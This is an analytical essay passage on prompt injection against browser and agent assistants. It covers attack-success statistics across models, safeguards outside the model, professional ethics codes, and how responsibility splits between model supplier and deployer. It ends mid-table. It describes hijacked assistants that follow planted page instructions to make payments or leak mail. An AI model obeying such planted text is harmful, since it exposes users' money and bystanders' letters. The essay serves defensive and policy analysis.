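| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios breached, safeguards on |
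|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test with safeguards on, fewer than 1 attempt in 500 succeeded, yet the attacker eventually succeeded in a tenth of the scenarios. The gap between single and repeated attempts was wider for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that in a computer-use test without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly what their target is, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. That is reasonable, but an attacker can also buy a subscription and practise on their own account.

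The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the most hopeful reading of the zero in the browser row. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of future attacks, no breaches in 129 would be compatible with a true rate as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. The sample is not random, because Anthropic selected strong attacks and made sure the model would see them. This makes the test harder than ordinary browsing, but future attackers will write pages that the test doesn't include. In a similar test with safeguards on, 0.3% of attacks succeeded against another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios the company calls low-severity.

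Comparing companies is harder. The security firm Gray Swan worked with British and American government institutes and several developers to build a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. According to Anthropic's card, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is reporting on its rivals here, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. Buyers could not easily check it against the rivals' own documents. In a comparison from spring 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI published one score, for known attacks on its connectors to other services, and Google published none for prompt injection. However, Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the company tests its browsing agent on thousands of simulated websites before release.

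Opus 5 is no longer the newest model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports similar or better results on every prompt-injection test it includes. But when tested as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. Anthropic announced a further release on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

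### Safeguards outside the model

Since the model may always be vulnerable to manipulation, David C puts more weight on ordinary code that limits what a manipulated model can do. He advises designers to assume that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. A company should hesitate to connect its customers' payment function to a model that reads strangers' emails if it would not let those strangers operate the function themselves.

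The simplest measure is to remove permissions. David C favours a rule from an online discussion, under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. An assistant that opens a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could do. But the rule's author expected it to "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*.

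A less drastic design separates untrusted text from the choice of actions. The assistant lists its steps from the user's request alone, before it opens any page, and ordinary code stops it from taking any other steps. If the user asked for a comparison of hotel prices, a page can supply a price but cannot add a payment. The page can still supply a false price, so the design protects the user's account better than it protects the user from being misled. It also works poorly for tasks like "Deal with the emails that came in today", because the assistant can't list the steps until it has read the emails.

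User confirmation works only if users pay attention. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges constant requests tire people and make them less careful about what they approve. The generally available version of Claude in Chrome asks less often by default and uses a classifier to block proposed actions that don't match the user's request. The classifier may well catch more attacks than a bored user would, but it is another learned system that attackers can study. According to Exame, Anthropic's documentation for its managed agents states that the model's behaviour is not a security control and advises customers to restrict network access to the destinations they need. This still leaves a gap, because permission to reach a site covers everything the agent can do there.

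Filters that discard suspicious pages can also discard too much. In tests that Help Net Security describes, an agent behind a detector called PromptGuard finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks under one attack, because the detector threw out emails and documents the agent needed. Users who get so little done will be tempted to switch the filter off.

Monitoring limits harm after an attack has begun. David C recommends logging what the model reads and which tools it calls, because attackers usually need several tries, and failed calls may reveal them early. But the logs would contain private letters, so logging also puts the people it protects at risk.

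Makers often combine several of these layers. If a scanner misses 1 attack in 10 and an action check also misses 1 in 10, only 1 in 100 gets past both, provided they fail independently. An attack that closely imitates the user's own request might fool both, making the true figure nearer 1 in 10. Older protections may also stop working. Browsers have long prevented one website from reading another's data, but according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), University of Washington researchers found that in four of seven browsers with assistants, a planted instruction could make the assistant carry data from one site to another.

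### Managing without a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not build robust models. They compare the expected harm from mistakes with and without a robust model, and their assumptions favour robustness. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and the robust model loses only some accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If a successful attack does no more harm than an ordinary mistake, the robust model is worth using only if z is less than A × p. For a model with 95% accuracy that meets attacks in 1% of cases, the limit is 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model with less than 94.05% accuracy would do more harm than good, even if training it were free.

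According to the paper, companies can also often deal with an attack by other means. For example, cryptographic signatures can reveal tampering with the training data without any change to the model. This is good advice for the photo album that sorts pictures of pets, and probably for many business systems that strangers never touch.

The result depends heavily on the relative cost of an attack. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same calculation allows the robust model to lose about 8.7 points of accuracy instead of 0.95. Raff and colleagues accept that an attack may cost orders of magnitude more than a mistake in lending, where an honest borrower may repay an erroneous loan but a fraudster moves the money abroad. Their calculation also counts only the company's costs, so it leaves out the harm to a bystander whose letters leak unless the company has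 to compensate them. It may be a sound guide to spending, but it can't determine what the company owes other people.

A browser assistant also differs from most of the paper's cases because its job is to read what strangers write, so one planted instruction on a popular page can reach every assistant that visits. Safeguards outside the model can often take the place of robustness for actions, such as when ordinary code stops a payment. They mostly can't for judgements about text, because ordinary code can't tell whether a summary is faithful.

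### What the duty could require

A duty to build in robustness could mean a duty to achieve a result, to make the best available effort, or to limit the system's use to what the remaining risk allows. These duties would require different things of the company whose assistant follows hidden instructions on 1 hostile page in 100. Legal texts do not always specify which duty applies. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness.

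The company could not release the assistant if it had to guarantee that no page would ever hijack it. Impossibility alone is no defence, because the company can always comply by not selling the product. The better objection is that the standard is too blunt, since, like the strict reading of the Cyber Resilience Act, it could keep even the page summariser off the market. Demanding a guarantee makes more sense for the product than for the model. Ordinary code can come close to guaranteeing that no web page can cause a payment to a new recipient, and a company that advertises a payment function could fairly be held to that.

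A duty of best effort measures a company against the state of the art, even when the state of the art is not good enough. It seems fairer to engineers, but it would allow everyone to release when the whole field is weak. The company has met this duty by trying every defence it knows, yet its users would still suffer about 10,000 hijackings in a million encounters with hostile pages. Anthropic's 11.2% may have been close to the best available in August 2025, but it was still a poor basis for giving an assistant access to a mailbox.

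The company still has a duty to test with attackers who adapt, to look for new kinds of attack as well as new wordings, and to repeat the work as methods improve. A start-up that rents its model also has a duty to make an effort. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, over twenty times the rate for Claude Opus 5. A start-up might have good reasons to choose the more vulnerable model, such as price, but it would then have to compensate with tighter permissions.

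The duty to limit the use is the one that follows from the NCSC's argument, and it fits the browser assistant best. Under this duty, developers assume that some hijackings will succeed and decide which powers are tolerable in that case. Suppose a million encounters with hostile pages lead to 10,000 hijackings, each resulting in a fraudulent payment of €500. Users then lose €5 million. Making the model ten times as robust would reduce the loss to €500,000. If instead ordinary code lets the assistant pay only recipients whose details the user has entered by hand, a hijacked assistant might pay the electricity bill too early. At perhaps €5 each, the 10,000 hijackings would cost €50,000, with no improvement in the model.

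Financial losses are easier to repair than leaks of confidential letters, because banks can sometimes return money but nobody can make a leaked letter confidential again. The company should therefore let the assistant draft replies but leave sending them to the user, and keep it from passing anything in the mailbox to a site the user did not choose. The assistant could also fill in a travel booking and leave the purchase to the user. Customers would lose some of the convenience they hoped for, and a few would switch to a less cautious rival. This inconvenience matters, but it falls on people who can choose another product, whereas the people who wrote the letters cannot.

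Better evidence of robustness should allow an assistant wider powers, but riskier powers need stronger evidence. Suppose the company improves its safeguards and the assistant then gets through a test of 129 hostile scenarios without a failure, as Claude Opus 5 did. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would still do this about 27% of the time. A clean result might therefore be enough to let the assistant book a refundable hotel room, but not to let it pay strangers.

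## What professional codes say about foreseeable risk

A foreseeable risk is a harm that a competent person in the developer's position would see as possible, even if the developer did not. Several professional societies have codes that tell their members how to deal with such risks. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and practitioners, adopted its present code in 2018. In 1999, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society issued a joint code for software engineers. IEEE, a large association of electrical and electronics engineers, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, each have a short general code.

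Professional codes place substantial duties on an engineer who knows about a flaw. But they don't define how much risk is acceptable, and the computing societies have little power over anyone who ignores the codes.

### Harm that nobody wants but everybody expects

The *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018) defines harm as negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". Its examples include unjustified disclosure of information and damage to property, so leaked letters and fraudulent payments count as harm. Under Principle 1.2, computing professionals should avoid harm by considering everyone their decisions affect, including a bystander whose letters are in a user's mailbox.

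Under the same principle, those responsible for unintended harm must undo or mitigate it as far as possible. If the harm is an intentional part of the system, they must make sure it is ethically justified. Harm from a known failure rate doesn't fit either description well. The company with the browser assistant does not want anyone's assistant hijacked, but it knows that some will be.

A case study in ACM's booklet suggests that ACM would treat the hijackings the company foresees as unintended harm. In the case study, a security team builds a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy criminal services at a web host, knowing that it might also damage honest customers' data. ACM treats that damage as unintended but expects the team to take extra precautions against it. By the same reasoning, the company must take precautions against the hijackings but need not justify them as if it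 had planned them. This seems too lenient, because the company needs to justify hijackings it expects, whether or not anyone wanted them.

Principle 1.3 asks professionals to disclose a system's limitations and potential problems fully "to the appropriate parties". Those parties surely include a user who is deciding whether to give the assistant access to her bank account, since the decision is hers, though a company might take the phrase to mean only its own managers.

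### Reassess often, or do not deploy

Principle 2.5 calls for "extraordinary care" in identifying and mitigating the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, professionals should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. The company could release the browser assistant under this rule, but because attackers will keep writing new pages, it would have to keep testing for as long as people use the assistant. A company that stopped testing at launch would break the rule even if no attack ever succeeded.

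Under Principle 2.9 of the ACM code, which covers security, "the best option may be to not implement the system" when misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. Hijackings of the assistant are predictable and, for now, unavoidable. But the word "may" leaves the decision open, and ACM does not explain which unavoidable harms are bad enough to rule out a product.

Under the rest of 2.9, professionals should monitor and patch systems after release, provide a way to report vulnerabilities, and make sure people affected by a data breach hear about it promptly. They should also make security features easy to use and discourage confusing precautions, so constant confirmation requests are a poor response to a known flaw.

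Responsibilities also grow with the number of users. Suppose each user's assistant meets ten hostile pages a year, and 1% of them hijack it. With 1,000 volunteers, the company can expect about 100 hijackings a year, few enough to investigate individually. With ten million users, it can expect a million. Under Principle 3.7, leaders should monitor how far their systems have become part of society's infrastructure, because their duties are likely to change as adoption grows. Where no appropriate standards of care exist, professionals have a duty to ensure that someone develops them. A company therefore can't treat the lack of an agreed safe rate for prompt injection as permission to choose its own.

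### Approving software only when it is safe

Clause 1.03 of the IEEE Computer Society's joint 1999 *Code of Ethics* comes closest to a rule about release. Engineers should approve software only if they have "a well-founded belief that it is safe". The software must also meet its specifications, pass appropriate tests and not diminish privacy. An assistant that passes all the company's tests would still fail this clause if the engineer had good reason to think it unsafe.

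A belief is well founded only if it rests on suitable evidence, and under clause 3.09 engineers should include an assessment of uncertainty with their estimates. Suppose the rate of 1 in 100 comes from 5 hijackings on 500 test pages. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is then about 0.3% to 2.3%, even before allowing for attackers who improve. An engineer who tells her manager only "1%" leaves out this uncertainty, which the manager needs to know about.

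Clause 3.01 allows trade-offs between quality, cost and schedule, and is more permissive about cost than the European Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act. But the employer and client must understand and accept significant trade-offs, and the user and the public must be able to consider them. A company that keeps its system's failure rate internal does not meet that requirement.

### The engineering codes and their recent interpretations

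The general engineering codes are shorter and put public safety first. IEEE members agree to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public" and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. IEEE Spectrum's *Board of Directors Approves Revisions to the IEEE Code of Ethics* reports that a later revision added a commitment to protect other people's privacy. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* also lists public safety as the first duty. Under NSPE's code, engineers must also notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority if their judgement is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property.

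NSPE's ethics board has since applied the code to artificial intelligence, in new opinions presented in NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review* (2025). In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer uses AI software to draft a report and prepare preliminary plans for groundwater works. The engineer checks the report thoroughly but only skims the plans, which lack safety features that local regulations require. The board found that the engineer acted unethically over the plans by not staying in "responsible charge". NSPE defines this as active engagement in the work from conception to completion, so reviewing documents afterwards does not count.

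The opinion concerns engineers who use AI, not those who release it, and the definition is awkward to apply to developers. A learned system's behaviour comes from training, so in one sense every developer reviews it afterwards. An engineer who chose the training data, the tests and the assistant's permissions could still claim to have been in charge of the product, but someone at a start-up who rented a finished model and tried it for a week could hardly do so.

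NSPE also says that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the standards for licensed engineers, and that upgrades deserve the same care as the first launch. The safety criterion plainly covers software that controls a power station. It is less clear whether it covers a browser assistant, which is more likely to lose people's money or leak their secrets than to injure them. In Britain, the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE, 2026) cited the rise of AI as one of its reasons for overhauling its code in April.

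### An engineer who is asked to approve the assistant

Suppose an engineer at the browser company ran the tests, and her manager now asks her to approve the launch. Under the codes, she has to report the failure rate, with its uncertainty, and press the company to tell users about it. She should not approve the version that reads mail and pays bills, because she has no well-founded belief that it is safe. If the company overrules her, she should raise the matter with someone who can stop the launch, and possibly with someone outside the company.

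She also has to be careful about what she discloses, because both computing codes protect confidential information and publishing the exact wording of a successful attack could help attackers. She can usually inform users and still meet her duty of confidentiality by telling them how often the assistant obeys strangers and what it could then do, while sharing the wording only with the people who work on defences.

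The codes are much less helpful if the company improves the product by removing the payment function and cutting the hijacking rate to 1 in 1,000. The ACM wants professionals to ensure "that all harm is minimized", but two conscientious engineers could reach opposite decisions from that phrase. One could decide against release because an assistant does the least harm if it is never released, while the other could take the phrase to mean the least harm compatible with selling the product, a standard that almost any product could meet.

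Structural engineers have a similarly vague duty to keep the public safe, but building codes specify the loads a floor must bear. No such figures exist for prompt injection. Some ACM members asked for more precise definitions of "harm" and "public good" in the 2018 code. The drafters declined, Communications of the ACM reported when it published the second draft, because social values change and because professionals should learn to judge such things for themselves. Those are decent reasons for leaving out a number, but a software engineer still has no limit to cite when her manager thinks the rate of successful attacks is low enough.

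The ACM policy office's *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) states that risks should be proportional to the problems a system addresses, and that developers should produce enough evidence of reliability that users do not have to take a system on trust. An assistant that saves someone a few minutes on an electricity bill offers a small benefit compared with the risk to their whole bank account. Proportionality is harder to judge when an assistant helps a blind user manage her own correspondence and the risk extends to the people who write to her.

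The codes also do not settle who decides. Under ACM's principle 2.6, a professional's ethical judgement is the final guide to whether she works on an assignment, so she controls her own part in the launch but not the launch itself. The 2022 statement leaves trade-offs to the professionals responsible, in consultation with the people affected. NSPE's *AI Advances* goes further. In it, Rick Guerra argues that a person with suitable credentials should have the authority to approve or reject features of an AI project. An engineer would have this veto only if the company or the law granted it.

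### How machine learning entered the ACM code

ACM's previous code dated from 1992. *Making a Positive Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM in December 2016, presented the first draft of a replacement. It reported that many recent questions to ACM's ethics committee had concerned artificial intelligence, machine learning and robotics. The draft added the principle on infrastructure, but its principle 2.5 did not yet mention systems that learn.

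The second draft called for extraordinary care with "self-changing systems" and included an early form of the rule to reassess risks or not deploy. The drafters wrote that they were responding to growing concern about algorithms produced by machine learning rather than directly by a designer. But they refused requests for explicit principles on AI because they thought that a code for the whole profession should not single out technologies and that the specific duties followed from the general ones.

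Commenters then complained that the draft overlooked opaque algorithms and systems that learn. According to Communications of the ACM's *ACM Code of Ethics*, the drafters agreed but avoided naming the technologies because they wanted wording that would also fit later inventions. For the third draft, they extended the principle on honesty to cover systems that are opaque even to their developers, and they wrote the new principle on security. ACM's side-by-side edition of the two drafts also shows a small change to 2.5, which had applied to systems whose future risks "are unpredictable" and now applied where they "cannot be reliably predicted". This makes the rule harder to escape, since a company that can estimate a failure rate might otherwise claim that its risks are predictable.

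The final text, adopted by ACM's council in June 2018, names machine learning after all. The articles about the drafts appeared before this change, so they don't explain it. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, Don Gotterbarn, one of the leaders of the revision, said the revision as a whole was meant to keep up with rapid change in fields such as cybersecurity and AI. The new wording closed a gap in the drafts, under which a company could have argued that its assistant was not "self-changing" because a language model's parameters usually stay fixed between releases.

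The drafters also added the sentence about not implementing a system after the third draft. At the same stage, they changed "should" to "must" in the rule that professionals report issues that might result in major risk. They chose between these words deliberately. They had counted 3 uses of "must" and 76 of "should" in the third draft, and they preferred "should" because principles can conflict, and a person who "must" follow two incompatible principles cannot avoid breaking the code.

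### What happens to someone who ignores a code

Under the 1992 code, ACM could only expel a member who broke it. The 2018 code allows milder sanctions, and an ACM ethics committee rules on complaints. But these procedures apply only to ACM's members and events. Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession* put the membership at nearly 100,000 in 2018, a small fraction of the world's programmers. Nobody has to join ACM to write or sell software, so an engineer it expelled could keep working.

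A licensed engineer has more to lose, because a US state board can suspend or revoke her licence, and without it she can't legally approve the plans for a public building. The licence also gives her some power, because an employer that needs her seal can't simply overrule her.

The two fields differ less than they seem to, though, because many states exempt engineers who design products inside a manufacturing company from licensing. Many people who design cars or appliances therefore have no licence either. Bad judgement about risk is also much harder to prove than some other kinds of misconduct. PDH-Pro's *Engineering Ethics in Practice*, a course provider's review of ten years of disciplinary actions in New York, mentions missed training, fraudulent filings, conflicts of interest and criminal convictions, all of which a board can establish from documents.

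Licensing for software engineers has had little success. The council that sets American licensing exams introduced one for software engineering in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. ACM opposed licensing in 1999, when its own council called it premature and doubted that it would make software more reliable.

### Whether developers are professionals in law

American courts have mostly refused to treat software developers as professionals who can commit malpractice, partly because developers need no licence or set course of training. In *Software as a Profession* (2020), Bryan Choi, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that courts should judge developers by the professional standard, meaning the customary practice of their field.

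In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi argues that this standard is appropriate when the service is essential, the risk of harm is severe, and a uniform duty of care is impossible to define. Medicine meets these conditions, and he thinks conventional software does too. AI work fits them less well because society does not yet depend on it as much, so it matters less if the threat of liability leads companies to offer fewer AI services.

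Professional status can protect developers, even though it sounds stricter. If most makers released browser assistants that obeyed 1 hostile page in 100, a company that did the same could cite custom in its defense. The browser assistant is also a weak candidate for this protection by Choi's own criteria, because most people can pay their bills without it.

Chinmayi Sharma, also a law professor, is more optimistic about the professional model. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), she proposes that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the new profession should set technical standards and police its members. Those standards could supply the figures that the present codes lack, but many of the people qualified to write the standards would work for companies that had to meet them. An exam could test whether engineers understand known risks, such as giving a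 model that reads emails from strangers access to a bank account. ACM's old doubts about reliability still have some force, though, because no exam can test knowledge of a fix that nobody has found.

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested the effect of ACM's code in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They presented 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and instructed some of the participants to consider the code in their decisions. The instruction had no observed effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

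The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the two groups were about equal, with 84 people in each, it could easily have missed a shift of up to about 15 percentage points in the answers to a single yes-or-no question. Eleven questions together are more sensitive than one, so a large effect is unlikely. The participants also had nothing at stake when they answered the questionnaire. Under a real deadline, people might give a code even less attention, though they might give it more if a colleague brought it up in a meeting.

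Research on other workplaces suggests that enforcing a code matters more than having one. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño pooled earlier studies of unethical decisions at work in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010). Once they allowed for other influences, having a code made no detectable difference, but people made fewer unethical choices where employers enforced one. Enforcement may not be the cause, since well-run firms may be more likely to enforce their codes. Still, this is discouraging for ACM, which can publish a code much more easily than it can enforce one.

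In *It's about Power*, a more recent study, David Gray Widder and colleagues (2023) describe a different obstacle. They surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often couldn't resolve the problems they had noticed, because their circumstances were insecure or their employers had other incentives. The study relied on self-reports and did not test a professional code. But if its account is right, helping engineers recognise a problem will often not be enough to get it resolved.

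### Codes as teaching and as grounds for refusal

ACM's drafters wrote in 2016 that a code in "the unread appendix of a book" has little influence, and ACM planned webinars, videos and other teaching materials for schools and industry. Someone who, as a student, discussed cases like the browser assistant may notice a problem sooner than someone who skims the code during an experiment. McNamara and colleagues tested only a brief instruction, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of years of teaching.

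Codes can also help people who have already made up their minds. According to its preamble, the 1999 code is a foundation that individuals and teams can appeal to, and it helps define what is improper to ask of a software engineer. Under clauses 5.11 and 5.12, managers should neither ask engineers to break the code nor punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns. The engineer at the browser company can therefore object on professional as well as personal grounds, because her manager is asking her to approve software she has good reason to think unsafe, which is against her profession's code.

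An engineer's objection that cites the code probably has most effect inside a company that cares about its reputation or has adopted the code as policy. If she cites the rule in writing, executives will also find it harder to claim later that nobody warned them. Under clause 6.13, engineers should report significant violations to the appropriate authorities if talking to the people involved is impossible or useless, but the law may not protect her from dismissal if she does. Her refusal to approve the release may not delay it, because a browser assistant doesn't need a licensed engineer's seal and the company can ask a colleague to approve it.

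## How responsibility is divided between engineer, developer and deployer

Everyone who helps release a browser assistant that obeys strangers may have a truthful explanation for their part in it. If one engineer refuses to approve the assistant, a colleague may approve it instead, relying on the test report. The tester can say they only measured the failure rate, the manager that they were keeping to a date the executives had chosen, and the executives that they had heard the risk was normal for the industry. If the company rents its language model, all of them can also blame the supplier, which can answer that it never told anyone to connect the model to a bank account.

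When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes AI supply chains as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find out who could remedy it. Within a single organisation, according to *No One to Blame* (2026), sharing responsibility among several roles, teams or levels of management can dilute it until nobody is answerable.

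*What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical systems, also cites the researcher A. Feder Cooper's point that people can use the inevitability of machine-learning bugs as an excuse. Letting the assistant pay bills was somebody's decision and was not inevitable, however tempting that excuse is for prompt injection.

### Causing, knowing, fixing and stopping

A person can have caused a flaw, known about it, been able to fix it, or had the authority to stop the release. Often only some of these are true of the same person, and they don't all support the same kind of responsibility.

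Helping to cause a flaw is, by itself, a weak reason to hold someone responsible. The people who labelled the training data and the researchers who invented the model's architecture helped produce a system that follows hidden instructions, but none of them could have known that a start-up would give it access to a mailbox. The executive who ordered the launch may be responsible even without having contributed to the flaw. Causation matters more when the work was careless, for example if an engineer left hostile web pages out of the training data to save a week.

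Anyone who knows about a vulnerability has a duty to report it. This applies to a tester who sees the hijackings and probably to an outside researcher who finds the same weakness. Neither is to blame for the launch if they reported the problem properly and had no say in the decision. People can also be responsible for a flaw they avoided finding out about.

Responsibility for prompt injection falls on the people who can limit the damage, since nobody can remove the flaw itself. For example, an engineer who sets the permissions for an assistant that makes payments can't make the model robust, but she can prevent it from paying new recipients. She is at fault if she could easily have done so and didn't.

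Authority to stop a release is the strongest ground for holding someone responsible, at least for the decision to release, because whoever has it can prevent the harm by withholding the product. An executive has a good excuse if she asked the right questions and a tester gave her false results, but not if she approved the launch without asking how often the assistant could be hijacked.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly proposes that regulators allocate responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the regulated organisation that uses the system remaining primarily responsible. This seems right as long as it isn't taken to mean dividing a fixed amount of blame. Suppose an unsafe product can launch only if five managers all sign, and they do. Any one of them could have stopped it, so each is fully answerable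 for signing, even though four others also signed. If the managers instead decide by majority and vote 5–0 to launch, no single manager could have changed the result, and each can use that as an excuse. They still did wrong by voting for an unsafe product, but the company could have avoided giving them that excuse by assigning the decision to one named person.

### What engineers told researchers up to 2023

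Three interview studies show how companies divided this work in the years before browser assistants. A new product does not automatically change the habits these studies describe.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations (sometimes one person did both jobs). All 28 said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only 6 were ready to assign staff to deal with attacks on machine learning, and only 5 had working knowledge of such attacks. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems.

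Many of these organisations assumed that their suppliers had dealt with the problem. Ten rented machine learning from online providers, and one respondent said they "expect them to provide these robust algorithms and platforms". Security analysts also assumed that free toolkits from large companies had already been tested against attacks. The sample had no start-ups and leaned towards cautious fields such as finance, government and security, so the average company was probably no better prepared.

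In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) asked why companies weren't building defences against attacks on machine-learning models. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited on the freelancing site Upwork without any mention of security. Nearly half had never heard of such attacks, and only one had built a defence against them. One participant had tested a model for vulnerability to attack before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards.

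Participants hadn't heard of these attacks partly because they learned what their projects, clients and training courses required. Almost none of these required knowledge of attacks, because the people who set the requirements hadn't heard of them either. Only one participant, a defence contractor, had been assigned work that explicitly included such attacks. Time and money were also reasons not to add defences. One participant said that a bank would not accept any loss of accuracy, so the security staff would have to adapt.

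Responsibility was mostly undefined among the freelancers Mink and colleagues studied. "It's not my problem, actually," said one participant, who thought the job belonged to a security programmer. Others named the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Some of this was honest error. One participant, for example, thought that attackers would need access to the company's internal systems to craft a misleading input, but they could have practised on the public interface. A few participants took on work that nobody had given them, such as removing private details from a dataset. Freelancers on one website may not be typical, and Mink and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

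Widder and Nafus studied responsibility across organisations in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022 preprint, published 2023). They interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects, and found that people at every level placed responsibility elsewhere. One participant, who made general-purpose tools, compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer then uses to make gun barrels. Another, who built translation demos from existing parts, disclaimed full responsibility for the underlying framework and left final responsibility to whichever client deployed the service. Even a technical lead whose company sold a finished product to its users was glad that program managers stood between him and the customers.

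Widder and Nafus trace much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity is good engineering, and nobody could build a browser without it. But a prompt injection attack can cross several modules. The model reads a malicious sentence, the browser supplies the user's login, and the payment function sends the money. An engineer can check any one of these parts and find that it works as specified.

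### Whether practice has changed

Practice seems to have improved, though the evidence on security is thin. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who saw no ethical or safety issue in their own work. Later studies found more awareness, more specialised jobs and more routine procedures, and some employees now have documentation among their performance targets. The review also found that training and organisational support still fell short, and that it was often unclear who owned the documentation. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and they covered fairness and transparency as well as security, so they can't show how many companies test for hijacking.

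In a survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations had a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in the 2025 edition. Of all organisations in the 2026 survey, 40% checked periodically and 24% only once, which leaves about a third with no process. The figures describe organisations that adopt AI tools rather than those that train the models, and a process can be anything from adversarial testing to a form that the vendor fills in. Other recent work is too small to help. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, partly recruited from a 2023 conference.

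Companies that build agents (assistants that act as well as answer) now include some controls. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. In 15, the agent asks for approval before certain actions, and 16 let people limit what the agent can reach. None used either of two kinds of defence that academic researchers study most: those that try to keep the agent to the user's original intention, and those that label text by how far to trust it.

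These controls are useful, but both depend on the user making good decisions. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) criticizes developers for often leaving security to vaguely worded instructions for the model, or to end users who can't fully assess the risk. In 2020 companies tended to leave the problem to their suppliers, but some now leave it to their customers, who can't pass it on to anyone else.

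Suppliers also have reasons to pass responsibility back to deployers. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies under which AI companies accept and pay for reports of flaws. OpenAI said it excluded model security issues because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This is a fair description of the technology. But if a start-up expects its supplier to deliver a robust model, and the supplier regards the weakness as unfixable, they can do business for years without either of them protecting the user.

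### When one firm supplies the model and another builds the product

In *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, Gupta and Dasgupta (2021) proposed dividing the work of defence by expertise. They listed the points where someone could attack a deployed system and matched each to a profession. Software developers would clean incoming data, operations staff would test sensors, network and IT security staff would protect communications and servers, and data scientists would examine the model itself. They also wanted these groups to plan the defence together.

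A company could use such a list to find jobs that nobody is doing, the gap that Mink and colleagues later described. The list fits prompt injection less well. Gupta and Dasgupta assign input to the software developers and the model to the data scientists, but a hostile page arrives as ordinary input and exploits a weakness in the model. They also don't specify who may stop a launch if a task goes badly, or consider that the data scientists may work for another company.

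Suppose two firms make the browser assistant. A supplier (the developer) trains the language model and rents it out, and a start-up (the deployer) builds the browser around it.

| | Supplier of the model | Start-up that builds the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Can know | How often the model obeys planted instructions in the supplier's tests, and how this changes between versions | Which accounts the assistant can reach, how often the finished product fails, and what happens to its users |
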